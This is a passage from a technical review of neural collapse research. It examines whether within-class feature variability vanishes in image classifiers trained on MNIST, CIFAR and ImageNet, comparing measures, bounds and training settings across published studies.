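Differences in level would matter less if all the measures rose and fell together, and in some experiments they do. Galanti and colleagues tracked their own measure and the covariance ratio on several smaller datasets, including a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and found that the two behaved essentially the same way.

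Xu and Liu found that measures of within-class variability can disagree. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with an added penalty that pushes features of the same class to point in similar directions. With the strongest penalty, the plain variance ratio was 10.0, up from 1.6 in the standard network, which suggests much less collapse. But the average cosine distance within classes (one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors) fell from 0.58 to 0.17, which suggests much more. The variability collapse index fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.67, and accuracy on unseen images hardly changed. The features may have gained scatter outside the span of the class means, which would raise the variance ratio without raising the index, and a longer overall mean, which would lower the cosine distance.

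On small datasets, a measure based on correlations can rise even as the covariance ratio falls. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) split each class's images into two random halves, calculated how strongly each pair of units in a layer correlates across the images in each half, and compared the results. In networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the covariance ratio of the last hidden layer fell by a factor of at least 300, while the difference between the two halves grew by a factor of 14 to 242.

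This result is compatible with NC1, although Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto present it as contrary. Their correlation measures the pattern of the remaining scatter, not its size, so shrinking every deviation within a class a thousandfold would leave it unchanged. Part of the rise could come from units that stay at zero for every image of a class, since such units have no defined correlation. After a correction for these units, the rise was smaller but still large on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-100, the correction left only 161 of 4,096 units, too few for a reliable result.

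### What "does not vanish" can mean

NC1 describes a limit. Hui and colleagues say that train collapse occurs when the features of every training image converge to the point for its class as the number of training steps goes to infinity, and they note that no experiment can measure this strictly. A positive value at epoch 300, however small, therefore neither proves nor refutes NC1. For example, a measure that fell like 1/ln t, where t is the epoch, would be 0.175 at epoch 300 and 0.109 at epoch 10,000, although its limit is zero.

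When a paper reports that variability does not vanish, it may be making any of three claims:

- The measure is still falling when training stops. This is compatible with NC1, and only longer training could show where the measure ends up.
- The measure has levelled off above zero. This is evidence against NC1 for that network and training method, provided that training could still have moved the features.
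- The measure is large relative to the separation between classes. This describes the features at one moment and doesn't show where they are heading.

A variance ratio that has dropped from 20 to 2 and is still falling may yet vanish, even though it is still large. If a ratio levels off at 0.001, NC1 is strictly false, but the class mean describes the features well enough for most purposes.

The disagreement about ImageNet is partly about whether to judge collapse by the trend in the covariance ratio or by its final value. Papyan and colleagues infer collapse because the ratio decreases during training. Zhu and colleagues look at the same curves, read the final ImageNet value as above 1, and conclude that the features have not collapsed. Both descriptions of the curve can be correct, since the ratio can decrease and still end above 1.

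It is hard to tell a measure that has levelled off from one that is still falling slowly. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* that the measures typically flatten at small positive values, and that there is no rigorous criterion for whether collapse has occurred. Part of the difficulty is that most training schedules reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Papyan and colleagues cut it tenfold twice during their ImageNet training, halfway through and three-quarters of the way through. A measure can flatten after such cuts just because the weights have almost stopped changing.

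Zhao and colleagues trained a small ResNet on Fashion-MNIST for 200 epochs with six optimisers. With all six, training error fell to nearly zero and the NC1 measure dropped by more than 95%. NC1 ended at 0.13 with Signum, where it was still falling, and at 0.20 with AdamW, a very common choice, where it had levelled off early. Although these final values are similar, the curves suggest that NC1 approaches different limits under the two optimisers.

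They also propose a test that can rule out full collapse. If NC2 and NC3 hold, the classifier's weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means, so they must sum to zero. If their sum grows during training, as it did with AdamW, at least one of these two properties fails. This doesn't determine whether NC1 holds, because each class's features could still converge to their mean even if the class means don't form a simplex frame.

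Some researchers set a threshold for collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* treats collapse as starting in the first epoch when the plain variance ratio falls below a fixed value. This is practical for comparing similar training runs, but a threshold for one measure does not carry over to another. With a cut-off of 0.5, the features in the invented example would count as collapsed by the spread ratio but far from collapsed by the plain variance ratio.

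### What makes two results comparable

Besides the formula, including any division by the number of classes, a published value needs at least the following details.

- **Images.** Training images and unseen images answer different questions, and the number per class matters too. A class mean calculated from a few images lies too close to those images, which makes the scatter look smaller. In the example, the plain variance ratio would come out at about 1.24 with five images per class and 2.11 with fifty, instead of 2.25. Xu and Liu used a subset of 50,000 ImageNet training images for some of their measurements, an average of fifty per class.
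- **Augmentation.** Papyan and colleagues trained without it. Xu and Liu trained on heavily altered images but measured the features on plain, centrally cropped ones. Measuring on altered copies would include the scatter between copies of the same photograph.
- **Epoch and learning rate.** A curve over the whole of training is much more informative than a final value. Hui and colleagues found more scatter when they trained on more CIFAR-10 images, but expect it to reach zero for every dataset size if training continues forever. A gap between two datasets at a given epoch may only reflect how fast each is collapsing.
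- **Training accuracy.** NC1 concerns the terminal phase, and accuracy on unseen images doesn't show whether a network has reached it. The ImageNet ResNet of Papyan and colleagues had reached that phase with a test accuracy of only 64%. Xu and Liu's ResNet-50s scored about 78%, which by itself says nothing about how well they fit their training images.
- **Centring.** A spread of 0.29 relative to uncentred means and one of 1.5 relative to centred means can describe exactly the same features.

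## Collapse on training images and on unseen images

NC1 is a claim about training images. A network could map all its training photographs of whippets to one point and still map new ones to scattered points. Hui and colleagues therefore split NC1 into separate claims for training images and new images, and found that the features of the two behave very differently.

### Three kinds of collapse

All three definitions hold the training set fixed and let only the number of training steps go to infinity.

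- Train collapse, as defined earlier: the features of every training image converge to the point of its class.
- Weak test collapse: there are C distinct points, and the features of every new image from the same source converge to one of them, though it may be the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: the features of every new image converge to the point of the class that is most probable given the image.

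Hui and colleagues require each kind of collapse to occur for training sets of every size. This requirement is easy to meet for train collapse, since a large network can fit a small training set as easily as a big one, but it makes strong test collapse impossible in practice. If strong test collapse held for a network trained on ten images, anyone could find the most probable class of a new photograph by checking which point its features land on, so ten images would be enough to build the best possible classifier. On ImageNet, ten training images would leave at least 990 of the 1,000 classes without an example.

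Weak test collapse is possible but unlikely. Hui and colleagues show that a network can have it if, after ordinary training, extra layers replace the classifier's features with a code for the predicted class. Every new image then maps to one of C points, even when the prediction is wrong. But they doubt that ordinary training would produce such features, because photographs vary continuously and the network would have to map that variation to a few isolated points.

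### The test-set experiments of 2022

Hui and colleagues looked for test collapse on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained ResNets, DenseNets (whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers) and VGG networks (an older design without such shortcuts), all without data augmentation. Each run lasted 80,000 steps, with 128 images per step, or about 205 epochs on CIFAR-10. Each ended with no training errors and a training loss below 0.00001.

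They measured strong test collapse with the plain variance ratio on test images, computed around the test images' own class means. For weak test collapse, they replaced the class means with points chosen by k-means, a clustering method that places a given number of points close to the data, and measured each image's distance to the nearest of these points.

In every combination of network and dataset, the variance ratio on test images stayed well above zero and well above the ratio on training images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weak measure was lower than the strong one, but it didn't approach zero either. Even on the ten-class datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, the training ratio was not always near zero after a few hundred epochs.

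Classification errors alone can keep the strong measure high. Suppose every unseen image landed exactly on one of C points in a simplex frame, but a share e of each class landed on the wrong points, spread evenly over the other classes. The mean of a class's unseen images would then be a = 1 − eC/(C − 1) times the class's own point, and the plain variance ratio would be (1 − a²)/a². With ten classes and 10% errors, the ratio is 0.27. The ImageNet ResNet of Papyan and colleagues misclassified 36% of its test images, which would give a ratio of 1.44. If all the errors of each class went to one other class, a different one for each class, the ratio would still be 0.86. So a network with that error rate cannot have a small variance ratio on unseen ImageNet images if its class means form a simplex frame and its errors follow either pattern, even if its training features have collapsed completely.

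### More training images

Hui and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 subsets of 12,500, 25,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images and on all 50,000, stopping each run when the training loss reached 0.000001. With more training images, the variance ratio at the end of training was higher on the training images (less collapse) and lower on the test images (more collapse), and test accuracy was better. A VGG network trained on subsets of Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern.

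Hui and colleagues caution that they took these measurements after finite training. With infinite training, they would expect only the test ratio to depend on the amount of training data. They also caution against treating the lower test ratio as the cause of the better accuracy. Widely scattered features produce erratic decisions, so any network that makes fewer test errors is likely to have less scatter on test images.

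We can't tell from this experiment what to expect on ImageNet. ImageNet's training set is about 26 times as large as CIFAR-10's, which might suggest more scatter on training images at the end of a run. But it has only about 1,280 images per class, close to the 1,250 in the smallest CIFAR-10 subset. Hui and colleagues varied the total number of images and the number per class together, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

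### When low variability carries over to new images

Galanti and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2021 paper, which is mainly about transfer to new classes. They proved that if the class-distance normalised variance V of two classes is small on the training images, it is probably small on new images of those classes too. With high probability,

V(all images) ≤ (V(training images) + B)(1 + A)².

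A and B depend on two sampling errors. Let ε₁ bound the distance between a class's mean over the training images and its true mean, taken over all possible images, and let ε₂ bound the corresponding difference in the features' average squared length. A is the sum of the two classes' ε₁ values, divided by the distance between their true means. B is the average of ε₂ + 2‖μ‖ε₁ + ε₁² over the two classes, divided by the squared distance between their training means, where ‖μ‖ is the length of a class's true mean.

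For example, if two class means have length 0.7 and are a distance 1 apart, and both sampling errors are 0.05, then A is 0.1 and B is 0.1225. Even if V is zero on the training images, the bound for new images is 0.148. The sampling errors typically shrink as one over the square root of the number of images, so a hundred times as many images would reduce the bound to about 0.012.

The result has several conditions:

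- The training images of each class are independent draws from the same source as the new images.
- There are many of them per class.
- The network's weights are bounded, which keeps the sampling errors under control.
- The class means stay well apart, since A and B have the distances between them in the denominator.

Kothapalli objects that practitioners seldom have enough labelled images to meet the second condition.

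Galanti and colleagues also tested the prediction by training wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes from each of several datasets. During training, V fell on both the training images and unseen images of the same classes. Kothapalli points out that on Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, V was still about ten times as large on test images as on training images, similar to the gap Hui and colleagues found.

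The two groups disagree more about the definition of "collapse" than about the measurements. In the bound, longer training can reduce V on the training images to zero, but only more training images can remove B. Hui and colleagues call it test collapse only if the variability vanishes for a fixed training set as training continues, and neither the theorem nor the experiments of Galanti and colleagues show that.

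Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, prove a related result for each class separately. They divide the features by the greatest feature length that any image can produce, so that scale doesn't matter. With high probability, the variance of these rescaled features over the n_c training images of a class differs from the population within-class variance, which is taken over all possible images of the class, by at most an amount of order 1/√n_c. The bound works in both directions, so with enough training images, a large spread on them implies a large spread on new images.

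The bound gives a rate, but probably not a useful number for ImageNet. It contains the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. If each of 20 layers could double the length of some vector, the product would be about a million, and dividing by the square root of 1,300 images would still leave about 29,000. The rescaled variance can never exceed 1, so a bound that large would not rule out any possible value.

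### Delayed generalisation

Sakamoto and Sato use their result to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training set while doing badly on new data, and then improves on the new data much later. They first bound the share of images of class c that the network scores higher for another class. If the mean of c is on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes, at distance m from it, and the population within-class variance of c is s², this share is at most 1/(1 + m²/s²). When m and s are both 0.3, the bound is 50%. If s then falls to 0.03, the bound is about 1%.

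Training can reduce s long after it has eliminated the training errors. In the proof by Jacot and colleagues, weaker weight decay delays collapse. Sakamoto and Sato build on that proof to show that the time needed to fit the training set doesn't depend on weight decay. Weak weight decay therefore leaves a long gap between fitting and collapse, and accuracy on new data can improve late in training.

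They tested this with a small fully connected network on MNIST, starting from weights eight times their usual size to provoke grokking. Early on, the network separated the training digits, but the features of unseen digits were so scattered that many lay on the wrong side of a boundary. Within-class variance on the training images later fell at about the same time as test accuracy rose, and stronger weight decay made both happen sooner. After 100,000 steps, the features of the training images in each class had gathered at a single point and training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was 88%.

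In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) observed a different order of events. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. Their clustering measure, based on V, began to fall while the network was still memorising its training examples and could not yet solve new ones. The two experiments used different tasks and normalised the variance differently, so their timing need not agree.

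Their second experiment is stronger evidence against a necessary link. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the loss that rewarded a high value of the clustering measure. After a brief drop, the measure rose for the rest of training, but accuracy on the training and validation images was the same as without the extra term. This doesn't contradict the error bound of Sakamoto and Sato, under which small within-class variance is only one way to achieve high accuracy.

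### What collapse implies about accuracy

Hui and colleagues ask whether good accuracy on unseen images requires each kind of collapse, and whether each kind guarantees it.

| Kind of collapse | Necessary for good accuracy? | Sufficient for good accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Train collapse | no | no |
| Weak test collapse | no | no |
| Strong test collapse | no | yes, but infeasible |

Good accuracy doesn't require train collapse. Hui and colleagues note that networks trained for less than one epoch, which process each image at most once and never fit their training set, can be as accurate on new images as networks that do fit it. Train collapse doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a network could map every training image to the right point and still map new images at random. This happens in milder form in practice. Kothapalli cites experiments from *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse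 with Unconstrained Features* in which ResNet-18s trained with three different optimisers collapsed on the training images but differed in test accuracy.

Whether train collapse and good test accuracy occur together depends on the data. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved that a three-layer network with a suitable two-stage training procedure reaches both approximate train collapse and a test error that shrinks as the training set grows. They assume that a flat boundary can separate each class from all the others, with some margin, in the raw inputs, which is almost certainly not true of ImageNet's pixels. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024), another paper by Hong and Ling, studies simple two-neuron classifiers on inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples. It shows that these classifiers can always collapse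 on the training set, but that every collapsed one makes many errors on new data if the noise in the data is large.

Low variability on unseen images is more informative, although the general guarantees are weak when there are many classes. Galanti and colleagues bound the error of a nearest-class-mean classifier by roughly 16(C − 1)V, with V measured over all possible images. This bound is below 100% only if V is less than 0.007 for ten classes, or less than 0.00006 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their bound is much tighter if the features of each class scatter equally in all directions. With 2,048 features and 1,300 images per class, it is then about 20V for ImageNet, which is still below 100% only if V is less than 0.05.

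Researchers who report that within-class variability persists on ImageNet have to say which images they measured. Substantial spread on training images counts against NC1 if the network has trained for long enough, but substantial spread on unseen images is expected even if NC1 holds perfectly. Zhu and colleagues define spread over the training images, but they take their ImageNet spread ratio of 0.33 from a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues and don't say, where they quote it, which images it describes. If it describes unseen images, misclassifications alone could produce a ratio that large. Their other piece of evidence, the covariance ratio above 1 in the ImageNet curves of Papyan and colleagues, doesn't have this ambiguity, because Papyan and colleagues measured it on training images.

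## What has been measured, from MNIST to ImageNet

The ImageNet curves that Zhu and colleagues cite come from a project in which Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks. They trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet). For each pairing of network and dataset, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each other dataset, which makes 30 ImageNet networks and 450 others. The published curves describe 21 networks, one per pairing, chosen because they had the lowest test error at the last epoch and not for how far they had collapsed.

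### How the 2020 networks were trained

Papyan and colleagues trained deeper networks on harder datasets. They used an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST, and a 19-layer VGG, a 152-layer ResNet and a 201-layer DenseNet on ImageNet. They also equalized class sizes, using 5,000 images per class on MNIST, 4,600 on SVHN and 600 on ImageNet. This left 600,000 ImageNet images, less than half of the full training set.

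All the networks were trained with cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent. Weight decay was 0.0001 on ImageNet and 0.0005 elsewhere. None of the networks used data augmentation or dropout, which switches off random units during training. The ImageNet networks trained for 300 epochs in batches of 256, or about 703,000 updates, and the MNIST networks for 350 epochs in batches of 128, or about 137,000 updates.

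Without augmentation, a network trains on exactly the same images in every epoch, which makes them much easier to memorise. The ImageNet networks could therefore reach the terminal phase. The threshold for this phase is 99.6% training accuracy, at which a network mislabels up to 2,400 of its 600,000 training images.

Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 networks, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, and the third was the DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

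| ImageNet network | Test accuracy at the start of the terminal phase | Test accuracy at the last epoch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 47.26% | 50.12% | +2.86 |
| ResNet | 65.41% | 64.45% | −0.96 |
| DenseNet | 65.04% | 62.38% | −2.66 |

Papyan and colleagues present better accuracy on new images as a benefit of training into the terminal phase, but only one of their three ImageNet networks supports this. They also measured robustness as the smallest change to a test image that alters the network's answer, relative to the size of the image. During the terminal phase, robustness rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks with very large gains account for most of the average.

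### What the curves track

At selected epochs, Papyan and colleagues passed all the training images through each network and computed the class means and covariances. Four of their measures concern the class means and the classifier's weights:

- **Equal lengths:** the standard deviation of the lengths of the centred class means, divided by their average length.
- **Equal angles:** the standard deviation of the cosines between pairs of centred class means.
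- **Widest angles:** the average absolute difference between those cosines and −1/(C − 1).
- **Alignment:** the squared distance between the matrix of weights and the matrix of centred class means, once each has been scaled to length 1. It is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular.

Papyan and colleagues also computed the first three measures for the classifier's weight vectors. The fifth measure, the covariance ratio, is the only one that tests NC1. They report that all five measures fall as training goes on, and they make no exception for ImageNet. They show the results as curves and quote no final values in their discussion.

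Random directions can also produce small values on the angle measures. A thousand random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another and would score about 0.018 on the widest-angles measure. An ImageNet network has to finish training well below that score for its angles to be closer to a simplex frame than chance would make them.

Zhu and colleagues find that NC2 holds only partly on ImageNet. In their networks, the classifier's weight vectors have nearly equal lengths, but the angles between them differ. The smallest angle between any two weight vectors in an ordinarily trained network is 58.4 degrees. In a simplex frame, every angle is above 90 degrees, whatever the number of classes, so at least one pair of classes in that network is far from the ideal angle.

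### How one set of curves produced two readings

The first row of panels covers one of the three kinds of network. From it, Zhu and colleagues read a covariance ratio of about 0.0001 on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues write of the same panels that the normalised variation "becomes negligible as training proceeds".

The panels have a logarithmic axis, so a fall from 100 to 1 looks as steep as a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001. If a network's features had nothing to do with the classes, the class means would differ only by chance. Each mean is an average over 600 images, so the variance of the means would be roughly 1/600 of the variance of single images, and the covariance ratio would be in the hundreds. A curve could start there, drop by a factor of several hundred and still finish above 1.

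A ratio of 1 also means something different for ten classes than for a thousand. Suppose the class means form a simplex frame and the scatter is even in all the directions that the frame spans. If the covariance ratio is R, the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between it and another class mean is

√((C − 1)/(2R)) standard deviations.

That is 2.1 standard deviations with ten classes and a ratio of 1, so a nearest-class-mean rule would often make mistakes. It is 22 standard deviations with 1,000 classes and the same ratio, and the rule would practically never fail. An ImageNet network would need a ratio of 111 for its classes to be as crowded as ten classes at a ratio of 1. A network can therefore fit nearly all its ImageNet training photographs with a covariance ratio above 1, as these did.

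The number of classes doesn't explain the whole difference between the datasets, though. At a ratio of 0.0001, the MNIST midpoints are 212 standard deviations away, about ten times as far as on ImageNet. If Zhu and colleagues have read the panels correctly, "negligible" fairly describes the MNIST features but not the ImageNet ones. A ratio above 1 means that, averaged over directions, the within-class variance is at least as large as the variance of the class means. A few directions in which the class means barely differ could account for much of the high ratio, because this measure gives them a lot of weight.

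### The spread ratio on MNIST and ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues also compare the spread ratio on MNIST and ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST with the settings they use for ImageNet and found an average ratio of 0.00075. For one digit, the typical deviation from the class mean was 0.0032, and the mean had a length of 6.75. On ImageNet they report a ratio of 0.3285, about 440 times as large.

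They took the ImageNet value from Cui and colleagues without naming the network or images used to measure it, so the two measurements may differ in more than the dataset. The choice of network alone can't explain a factor of 440, but the ImageNet value of 0.3285 could change with a different network or set of images.

The spread is much higher in another ImageNet network. Xu and Liu report an average within-class cosine distance of 0.58 for their standard ResNet-50, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.42. If the features of a class all have about the same length, the average cosine within the class is ‖μ_c‖²/(‖μ_c‖² + s_c²). The squared spread ratio is then 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, and the spread ratio is about 1.2. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the spread ratio of one ImageNet network can be more than three times that of another.

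### Full ImageNet with modern training

Xu and Liu's ResNet-50s are much closer to ordinary practice than the 2020 networks. These networks were trained on all of ImageNet for 300 epochs with AutoAugment, which applies strong, automatically chosen alterations to the images. The alterations make the training images harder to fit, so the networks may not have reached the terminal phase.

Xu and Liu recorded four measures every 20 epochs: the covariance ratio (without the division by C), the plain variance ratio, the within-class cosine distance and their own variability collapse index. They compared a network trained with cross-entropy with two trained with squared error, one of them with a different learning-rate schedule. All four measures fell in all three networks. The networks trained with squared error ended up more collapsed, so the loss function affects how much spread remains even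 when the data and the type of network stay the same.

The values at the end of training were far from zero. The standard ResNet-50 had a plain variance ratio of 1.6, or about 1.7 after correcting for the small sample of about fifty images per class.

The index of 0.72 for the same network also sets a lower limit on its covariance ratio. The index is the average of r/(1 + r) over 999 directions, where r is the within-class variance in a direction divided by the between-class variance. Because r/(1 + r) rises more and more slowly as r grows, an average of 0.72 requires the average r to be at least 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6, and the covariance ratio cannot be lower than that. This independently supports the reading by Zhu and colleagues, since a different group, using the full dataset and a different training method, also produced an ImageNet network with a covariance ratio above 1.

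The falling curves show that the features became more compact relative to the distances between classes, even though the scatter outside the span of the class means kept growing. The variability collapse index also fell on unseen ImageNet images, but this is a much weaker result than test collapse as Hui and colleagues define it.

### Vision transformers

Xu and Liu also trained two small vision transformers on ImageNet, DeiT-T and DeiT-S, which have 192 and 384 last-layer features. Both have fewer features than classes, so the class means span the entire feature space, and an increase in scatter in any direction would affect the measures. The downward trend was clearer than in the ResNet-50s.

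These transformers cannot satisfy NC2, because a simplex frame for 1,000 classes needs 999 dimensions. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, make the same point about ViT-B, a larger vision transformer with 768 features. NC1 does not require a minimum number of dimensions, so variability collapse could still occur in these networks.

Kim and Yoon develop a method for detecting images that belong to none of the training classes. They regard perfect collapse as rare in practice, so their theory assumes only that every image's features lie closer to their class mean than half the distance between two class means. If the centred class means have length 1, half the distance between them is about 0.71. In Xu and Liu's ResNet-50, which has a plain variance ratio of 1.6, features typically deviate from their class mean by 1.26 on the same scale, so most images probably violate even this weaker assumption.

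Their detector nevertheless outperforms earlier methods of the same kind on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and two transformers. An image from a known class usually lies much closer to one class mean than to the others, when distances are adjusted for how the features scatter, and the detector relies on this difference. Features can have this property without forming tight clusters.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

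The measures do not always fall together on smaller datasets either. Xu and Liu trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with three settings, all reaching a test accuracy of at least 92.1%. The covariance ratio and the variability collapse index fell in all three, but the plain variance ratio and the cosine distance showed no consistent trend. Xu and Liu attribute this to scatter outside the span of the class means, which can occupy far more dimensions when there are only ten classes. Their ImageNet networks therefore collapsed more consistently during training than their CIFAR-10 networks, as measured by the plain variance ratio.

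Two groups disagree about whether the covariance ratio falls on CIFAR-100. Papyan and colleagues report that it fell in all their networks. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found no significant decrease, and their values were mostly noise. They trained a VGG-11, a ResNet-18 and a six-layer fully connected network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without augmentation and with squared error as the loss, and computed the ratio after each hidden layer they studied. On the four datasets other than CIFAR-100, the ratio declined through the early layers and then levelled off, so the networks had mostly grouped images of the same class long before the last layer.

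This result probably reflects the training and the measure more than CIFAR-100 itself. Parker and colleagues used weight decay of 0.00001, one-fiftieth of the 2020 value, and in the proof by Jacot and colleagues the time needed for collapse is inversely proportional to weight decay. One would also expect noise from a covariance ratio that includes directions with almost no between-class variance. Squared error is unlikely to be the cause, since Xu and Liu found that it led to more collapse on ImageNet.

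The CIFAR-100 networks did satisfy NC4 on their training images, meaning that in the final layers, choosing the nearest class mean gave the same answer as the full network. NC4 requires each image to be closer to its own class mean than to any other. This is possible while the scatter within classes is still large, so NC4 is poor evidence for variability collapse.

### Networks fine-tuned on a new task

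Practitioners often fine-tune a network that someone else trained on a large dataset, meaning they continue training it on their own data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured the covariance ratio in such networks to learn why replacing and retraining only the last layer, on images or texts held out of the original training, improves accuracy on rare groups within a class. They first guessed that neural collapse had distorted the original classifier, so finding collapse would have supported their guess.

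They used four datasets, each of which contains a misleading clue:

- Waterbirds: photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background usually matches the type of bird.
- CelebA: portraits labelled by hair colour, with very few blond men.
- CivilComments: online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label.
- MultiNLI: pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negations are especially common among the contradictions.

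Hill and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for the pictures and the language model BERT for the texts. The covariance ratio fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. At the end, the ratios on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. They conclude that collapse happens after the usual amount of training, if it happens at all, and gave up their first explanation.

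Hill and colleagues' measurements are harder to compare with the others, partly because they used different features. Their ResNet-50 vectors have 100,352 entries, which is 49 times 2,048, so they appear to have taken the features at 49 positions in the picture, before the network averages them into the 2,048 numbers that the classifier receives. Their covariance ratio would still count scatter that disappears in the averaging. Their text vectors are also many times longer than BERT's usual 768 features.

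The measurements are also imprecise. Calculating the ratio exactly with vectors this long would take about 150 gigabytes of memory for each picture dataset, so Hill and colleagues estimated it. The trace of a matrix A equals the average of zᵀAz over random vectors z whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a computer can calculate each product without storing A. They used ten random vectors for the pictures and three for the texts. With only two classes, as in three of the four datasets, Σ_B has a single nonzero eigenvalue. The typical error of one estimate is then at least √(2/K) of the true value for K random vectors, or 45% for ten and 82% for three. Errors of that size could hide a slow decline, but not a fall by a factor of a hundred.

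### Which claim each measurement supports

The claim that within-class variability does not vanish on ImageNet is best supported when it means that the spread is large relative to the separation between classes. By this standard, the 2020 networks and Xu and Liu's ResNet-50 both have substantial scatter, and the calculation from the variability collapse index doesn't rely on values read from a graph.

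There is much less evidence that the within-class spread on ImageNet has reached a lower limit. Papyan and colleagues saw the covariance ratio keep falling well into the terminal phase, and Xu and Liu's measures also fell during training. Both groups lowered the learning rate as they trained, which could itself flatten the end of a curve. The clearest plateaus come from the fine-tuned networks, but those were measured on other datasets and with an unusual choice of features.

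| Dataset and network | Training | Measure | Value or trend | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one type of network (Papyan and colleagues, as read by Zhu and colleagues) | 350 epochs, no augmentation | Covariance ratio | About 0.0001 | Nearly complete collapse |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 (Zhu and colleagues) | Same settings as for ImageNet | Spread ratio | 0.00075 | Nearly complete collapse |
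| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Xu and Liu) | Three settings, test accuracy at least 92.1% | Covariance ratio and plain variance ratio | The first falls, the second has no consistent trend | Depends on the measure |
| CIFAR-100, three networks (Parker and colleagues) | Squared error, no augmentation, very weak weight decay | Covariance ratio | No significant fall, noisy | Levelled off, but only weakly |
| ImageNet, 600 images per class, one type of network (Papyan and colleagues, as read by Zhu and colleagues) | 300 epochs, no augmentation, terminal phase reached | Covariance ratio | Falls, ends above 1 | Large relative to separation, possibly still falling |
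| ImageNet, network not named (Cui and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues) | Not stated | Spread ratio | 0.3285 | Large, but relative to uncentred means |
| Full ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Xu and Liu) | 300 epochs, strong augmentation | Plain variance ratio; variability collapse index | 1.6; 0.72 | Large relative to separation, possibly still falling |
| Full ImageNet, two small transformers (Xu and Liu) | 300 epochs, strong augmentation | All four measures | Clear fall | Possibly still falling |
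| Waterbirds and CelebA, ResNet-50 (Hill and colleagues) | Fine-tuned for over three times the usual length | Estimated covariance ratio | Early fall, then roughly flat | Levelled off |
| CivilComments and MultiNLI, BERT (Hill and colleagues) | Fine-tuned for over three times the usual length | Estimated covariance ratio | Early fall, then roughly flat | Levelled off, with larger measurement error |

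## Why the spread persists on hard datasets

Researchers have attributed the remaining scatter within ImageNet classes to short training, data augmentation, bad labels, the limits of the network, the number of classes and the choice of optimiser. Papyan and colleagues trained their 2020 ImageNet networks into the terminal phase without augmentation, and the covariance ratio, as Zhu and colleagues read it, still ended above 1. Neither short training nor augmentation can therefore be the whole explanation.

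### Training may stop too early

NC1 describes the terminal phase of training. A network that still mislabels many of its training images hasn't reached that phase, so scatter in its features isn't evidence against NC1. Zhu and colleagues point out that practitioners usually decide when to stop training based on validation accuracy, and stop long before collapse could be complete. Stopping early makes sense on ImageNet, since two of the three 2020 networks became less accurate on unseen images during the terminal phase.

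If early stopping alone caused the spread, more training would keep shrinking it towards zero. The 2020 curves are compatible with this, because the ratio was still falling well into the terminal phase. The fine-tuned networks of Hill and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because their ratio stayed roughly flat after an early drop, though those results come from other datasets.

The few training images that a network still misclassifies in the terminal phase add very little to the within-class spread. Suppose a network maps 99.6% of each class's images exactly to that class's point and distributes the other 0.4% evenly over the other classes' points. If the points form a simplex frame, the plain variance ratio is only 0.008. The network would have to misplace 29% of its training images for the ratio to reach 1. A ratio above 1 at 99.6% training accuracy must therefore come mainly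 from images that the network classifies correctly.

Training error and training loss are also poor measures of how far collapse has progressed, so a small loss doesn't mean that a network has trained long enough to collapse. Sakamoto and Sato showed that weaker weight decay delays collapse without delaying the fit to the training set. Zhao and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in momentum, the share of each update that carries over into the next. The runs, with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9, reached almost exactly the same training loss, but their final measures of collapse differed considerably.

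### Augmentation gives the network more to fit

Augmentation adds variation within each class. If training crops a random 224×224 square from a 256×256 photograph, the square can take 33 positions in each direction. With mirror images, that makes 2,178 versions of every photograph, and 300 epochs of training use at most 300 of them.

In the unconstrained features model this would make no difference, because every version would have its own free vector and move to the class mean. A real network may be unable to fit them all. Some crops also remove the object. For example, a crop of a whippet photograph that contains only grass may look just like a crop from another class.

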